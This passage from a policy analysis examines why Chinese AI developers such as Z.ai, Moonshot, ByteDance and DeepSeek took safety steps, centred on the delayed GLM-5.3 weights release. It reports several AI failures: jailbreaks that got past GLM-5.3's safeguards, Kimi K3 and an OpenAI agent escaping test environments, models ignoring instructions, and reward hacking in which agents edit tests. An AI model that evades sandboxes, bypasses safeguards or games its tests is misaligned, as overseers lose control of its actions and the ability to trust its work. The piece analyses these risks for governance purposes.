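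Protected reporting would make bad findings less dangerous for the company that records them. Under the European code, a developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. Zhang and colleagues also recommend investigating the causes of incidents without assigning blame. China already has some policies that could support such a system. TC260's emergency guidelines sort AI incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, although Concordia AI notes that they mention frontier risks only briefly. TC260 also favors regulatory "sandboxes", controlled settings where companies can make mistakes and correct them. But developers would have to believe that the protection would survive a political crackdown. If officials used one voluntary report as evidence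 during a campaign, developers would probably submit few others.

Permanent inspectors could learn how each developer works and check whether safeguards promised a year earlier are still in place. They would most directly address the shortage of skilled staff, but a permanent office can also be weakened. In April 2026, the White House removed the new head of the US government's AI testing center after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its evaluations. A Chinese office would face pressure from ministries that want national champions to grow.

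Outside testers can do some of the testing on models that are already public. Concordia AI runs a platform that repeatedly evaluates frontier models. In August 2026, Concordia reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. This resembles the continuous monitoring that revealed the rebound at Chinese power plants, except that it begins only after a model is released.

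The last design would reward developers directly, by exempting careful ones from campaigns. Feng found that Chinese legal scholars do not expect campaigns to disappear and mostly look for areas to exempt, so that ordinary rules can apply more widely. A developer that had passed its evaluations, reported its incidents and kept its safeguards running could be spared a campaign's extra inspections and blanket orders. Many of the factory owners van der Kamp interviewed never got that protection. But a clean record with one model is weak evidence about a much stronger successor, so the exemption should lapse with each major new model until the developer has tested it.

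## What has moved Chinese developers to take safety steps so far

In August 2026, Z.ai finished a model and withheld its weights for two weeks because it considered the model too good at hacking to release immediately. No Chinese rule clearly required the delay, and the CAC did not list it among the results of its AI campaign. Other Chinese developers have also taken safety steps that campaigns don't obviously explain. Their reasons matter because some would still apply when enforcement is lenient.

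### The GLM-5.3 release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday, August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company would delay releasing the weights while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. In a post quoted by traeai, the company acknowledged that the model's abilities help defenders but "also create clear dual-use risks".

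Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was much better at attacking software than GLM-5.2, which the company had released in June. By Z.ai's own figures, the model's score on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, rose from 77.2 to 84.5. Its score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real vulnerabilities into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 (Cornelißen 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Z.ai wrote in the model's documentation that these abilities had "emerged" faster than expected. But according to Axios, the company had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice, so the surprise can only have been about how much the training improved these abilities.

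Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Only the refusal training is built into the released weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after release.

Zhipu's testing partners for GLM-5.3 included Tsinghua and Nankai universities, the security company Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the tests found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. These findings are good advertising for Zhipu and useful to defenders, who can fix the flaws before attackers find them. But the tests measured what the model can do for a skilled user, not whether it would refuse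 to help a criminal.

The weights appeared on Hugging Face on August 28. The license was stricter than the usual open-source one, but only for very large companies. According to IntuitionLabs' *GLM-5.3 vs GLM-5.3-Flash deployment*, a business that hosts models for others must pass a Z.ai security review if it and its affiliates have more than $10 billion in revenue over any 12 months. This could stop a big cloud provider from offering the model carelessly, but a hacking group has no reason to follow the license. Hardware is a bigger obstacle for amateurs, since Cornelißen puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes.

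Outside tests after the release raised concerns. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so other testers should repeat the comparison. In October the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattack simulations at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. The model also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

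The delay therefore gave defenders a short head start but did not produce safeguards that held. A researcher at Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese lab had previously publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights. Anthropic had already restricted a model for similar reasons that spring, giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. The main difference is that Z.ai's restriction had an end date. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using their models most capable of hacking.

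### Moonshot AI, ByteDance and DeepSeek

Other developers' steps are less well documented. In October 2026, Concordia AI reported that Moonshot AI had curbed cyber offense in its Kimi models and that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. It also covered DeepSeek's work on reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score in training without properly doing the task.

By then, Moonshot had received months of bad publicity about its Kimi K3 model. Government testers had K3 attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In August, K3 also got around the restrictions of a British government test environment, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk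 of AI escaping human control* (2026). This embarrassment could explain the new limits on Kimi.

Companies may also have taken these steps to comply early with rules they expected. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) describes draft controls on 23 AI technologies, which would prohibit malicious-code generation and restrict vulnerability discovery. Concordia AI's October 29 newsletter covered both Kimi's limits and the export controls.

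ByteDance's department is hard to judge from its existence alone. It could test new models for dangerous capabilities, or it could mostly do the content review that ByteDance has done at scale since 2018. Its staff's expertise and its power to delay a launch would be better evidence than its size.

DeepSeek has a strong commercial reason to work on reward hacking, because customers won't pay for a coding agent that edits the tests instead of fixing the program. The company has also been frank about the problem. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by founder Liang Wenfeng, warned that agents' behavior can be "untrustworthy". Reward hacking is one of the few areas where making the product better and making it safer take much the same work, at least while the failures are small enough for engineers to notice.

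### Whether companies kept their promises

The 17 companies that made safety commitments in December 2024 could repeat them at the World AI Conference in Shanghai the following July. The new version put slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, was absent from the second, and that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

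The promise to be open about what models can do is the easiest to check. SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026) gives more detail on SemiAnalysis's count of 857 Chinese model releases, only nine of which had published safety results at launch. Results for another 16 came later, after a median delay of 42 days and, in one case, 349 days. Of the nine launch documents, only four covered how safely the model behaved, and three reported tests of its capabilities in cyberattacks or biology. GLM-5.3 came closest to having a proper assessment of those capabilities.

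The count goes back to 2021, so it includes many releases from before developers had promised anything. Models trained to reason at length are a better test because nearly all of them are recent. About 93 percent of them had no published results, only slightly better than the overall figure, so the promises don't seem to have changed publication much.

Law seems to have worked better outside China. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five American developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Those frameworks still had gaps, including vague thresholds and a lack of truly independent audits. But companies that ignored the deadlines could face a penalty, which put pressure on them that the Seoul commitments did not.

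### What Concordia AI's risk monitoring found

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform repeatedly tests Chinese and foreign models for risks in four areas: cyber offense, biological, chemical and loss of control. It gives each model a Risk Index in each area.

An earlier round, described in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, found record highs in all four areas. The figures show the highest risk index any model had reached so far, so they can't fall when other models improve.

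| Area | Rise in the highest Risk Index over a year |
|---|---|
| Cyber offense | 31% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |
| Loss of control | 50% |

OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices, while DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax had early spikes in cyber offense, followed by declines. These declines came before the 2026 campaign, so the changes the CAC reported at DeepSeek and MiniMax in July 2026 can't have caused them.

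Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter of the year, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This makes sense if developers work on problems that other people can see. Anyone can ask a chatbot for a virus and post the answer online, but a tendency to deceive testers is much harder to demonstrate, and few customers ask about it. Alvin Wang Graylin, who met representatives of Chinese labs at the 2026 conference for the Asia Society, found that loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention.

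The severalfold rise in the indices that Concordia AI reported on August 12 is harder to interpret. A risk index can rise because models have become more capable, even if their safeguards are no worse. Several models had also crossed a threshold, which can make an increase look sudden even though models just above and just below it may differ little. Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of the platform on July 19, and any change in the tests or scoring would make the August figures hard to compare with May's. The rise is therefore a good reason to worry about what the newest models can do, but weak evidence that developers had become careless.

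The results also cover foreign developers and do not isolate the effect of Chinese regulation. If misuse safeguards were improving in several countries at once, a Chinese campaign would be unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

### Comparing the explanations

#### Campaigns

The 2026 AI campaign can't easily explain why Z.ai treated GLM-5.3 differently from GLM-5.2, because it was running when both models came out. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, during the first phase, apparently without a public safety delay, and released GLM-5.3 during the second. The second phase was about harmful content, whereas Z.ai's stated reason for the difference was GLM-5.3's skill at hacking.

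Campaigns could still have helped indirectly. That summer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, told the regulator about a new system for reviewing conversations, and engineers who have built one kind of filter can more easily build another. The case that campaigns helped is strongest for safeguards against misuse, such as MiniMax's blocking of requests for viruses, and weakest for delaying the release of weights and studying reward hacking, neither of which was on the CAC's published list of targets.

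#### Private guidance and state support

Officials may have influenced Z.ai without a campaign. Z.ai attended a Commerce Ministry meeting, which Reuters revealed in July 2026, about limits on the most advanced models. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, the ministry wanted to discuss curbing foreign access, and the options went as far as barring public release. Having just heard this, Z.ai would have had good reason to show that it could release a dangerous model responsibly.

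There is no direct evidence that this is why Z.ai waited. Leaders of Chinese labs told Graylin at the conference that they faced no government pressure to close their weights. He thought that the leaders might not yet know about the policy, that officials might disagree about it, or that the proposed restriction might be narrower than a general ban. The ministry may also have cared more about keeping technology from foreign rivals than about hacking, and a two-week delay followed by worldwide release would not have kept the technology from them.

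Public guidance also became more specific. In guidelines issued in May, the CAC and other agencies told developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents, and named "operational loss of control" as a risk. DeepSeek's work on agents fits those guidelines closely, but fits the company's commercial interests just as well.

State support mostly encourages developers to publish their model weights. Cheung and Wang describe open weights as part of a national strategy to reduce the effect of American export bans, expand the market for Chinese chips and spread Chinese technical standards. Graylin says DeepSeek has no conventional business model and thinks its valuation depends partly on expected state support. That expectation and the state's stake in DeepSeek give officials more influence over the company, but they could use that influence to ask for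 faster releases as easily as for more careful ones.

#### Customers abroad, investors and courts

Foreign customers probably matter more to Chinese developers than they did a few years ago. Graylin reports that text and general-purpose assistants earn little in China and that foreign demand has become the labs' main source of growth. Those customers can read foreign governments' test results, some of which cover Z.ai's models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published by the US government's AI testing center, CAISI, five weeks before the GLM-5.3 announcement, rated the older model's safeguards and security "mixed". Axios reported that the Trump administration was also considering ways to regulate open models, which gave Z.ai another reason to look careful abroad.

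But customers don't always want stricter safeguards. In July, an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because American models with tighter restrictions refused to help. A developer could reasonably conclude that a model that will discuss attacks sells better to defenders. It would be hard for the developer to serve defenders while refusing everyone else, especially once the weights are public.

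Z.ai and MiniMax also have public shareholders, because both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. A company selling shares has to warn investors about serious risks to its business, which could include misuse of its models and sudden changes in regulation. Such a warning protects the company if shareholders later complain that they weren't told, but it doesn't oblige the company to reduce the risk. Anthropic's prospectus even mentions worries about existential danger, according to Thorbecke, yet Anthropic continues to build stronger models.

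Courts have put only moderate pressure on developers. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes an opinion from the Supreme People's Court that takes the same fault-based approach to AI software as the Hangzhou ruling. The official commentary adds that developers and providers owe a higher duty of care when a system acts more autonomously. But the monitor lists the opinion among developments from mid-September to late October, so it came too late to explain what Z.ai did in August.

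#### Competition and the developers' own concern

Competition usually discourages delay. Thorbecke cites a count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China, and a company that waits gives its rivals time to catch up. Competition can also encourage caution if customers begin to compare companies' safety. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that the Chinese industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. Z.ai may have delayed partly to imitate Anthropic's restricted release, which had made danger look like a sign of a model's quality.

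Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, suggested another explanation for the industry's limited interest in these risks. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance.

The GLM-5.3 case supports part of his argument. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai became cautious when its next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap further. But Kimi K3's escape from its test environment suggests that Chinese developers can already feel some of the risks at their present pace. Xu's remark is also a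 poor argument for going faster, because a company that first notices a danger in a finished model has little time to deal with it (Z.ai gave itself two weeks).

Some developers are uneasy about what they are building. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post from September by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his work within a year. Liu wrote that if he slowed down, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He was worried about losing his job and about a few companies controlling the best AI. He proposed making frontier models open and cheap, so his concern, though sincere, would not lead him to hold back weights.

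The most plausible explanation is that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 because the model's abilities alarmed the company when caution also made business and political sense. The evidence doesn't show how much each motive mattered, and Z.ai may not know either. The campaign adds little to this explanation.

### Which steps would probably survive lenient enforcement

A developer is more likely to keep a safety step if it benefits from it. The judgments below assume a year or two in which Chinese regulators pay little attention to AI safety and no new export controls take effect.

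| Step | Reason to keep it | Reason to drop it | Likely to survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's work on reward hacking | Makes agents more reliable | Fixing visible failures may seem enough | Yes |
| Screening requests on a company's own service | Already built; prevents embarrassing stories | Refusals annoy some paying users | Mostly |
| ByteDance's safety department | Closing it would look bad | It can shrink or turn to other work | In name, at least |
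| Moonshot's limits on cyber offense | Foreign governments keep testing Kimi | Security customers want fewer refusals | Uncertain |
| Publishing safety results at launch | Helps with cautious customers | Few rivals do it | Only at some companies |
| Delaying weights for safety tests | Avoids blame for an attack | Costs time in every release | Only for unusually dangerous models |

The delay is the easiest of these steps to drop because Z.ai would have to choose it again for each model. It would be easier to repeat if the company wrote down which test scores require a delay and how long it must last, as the Seoul commitments already called for. Without such a rule, staff who want to wait have to persuade colleagues each time, and those colleagues can point out that a competitor is about to launch.

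A serious attack using GLM-5.3 could make delays more common by showing other developers how a hurried release can hurt them. Several months without such an attack could make delays less common, since Z.ai might conclude that waiting two weeks was enough, or that it didn't need to wait at all.

The draft export controls could leave companies with less say over when to release a model. If the final version restricts tools for writing malicious code or finding vulnerabilities, a developer may need permission before it publishes a model like GLM-5.3 worldwide, even if its managers aren't worried about it. But an export rule would not cover a dangerous model that stayed inside China, and officials could approve a model because it served national strategy without checking whether its safeguards worked.
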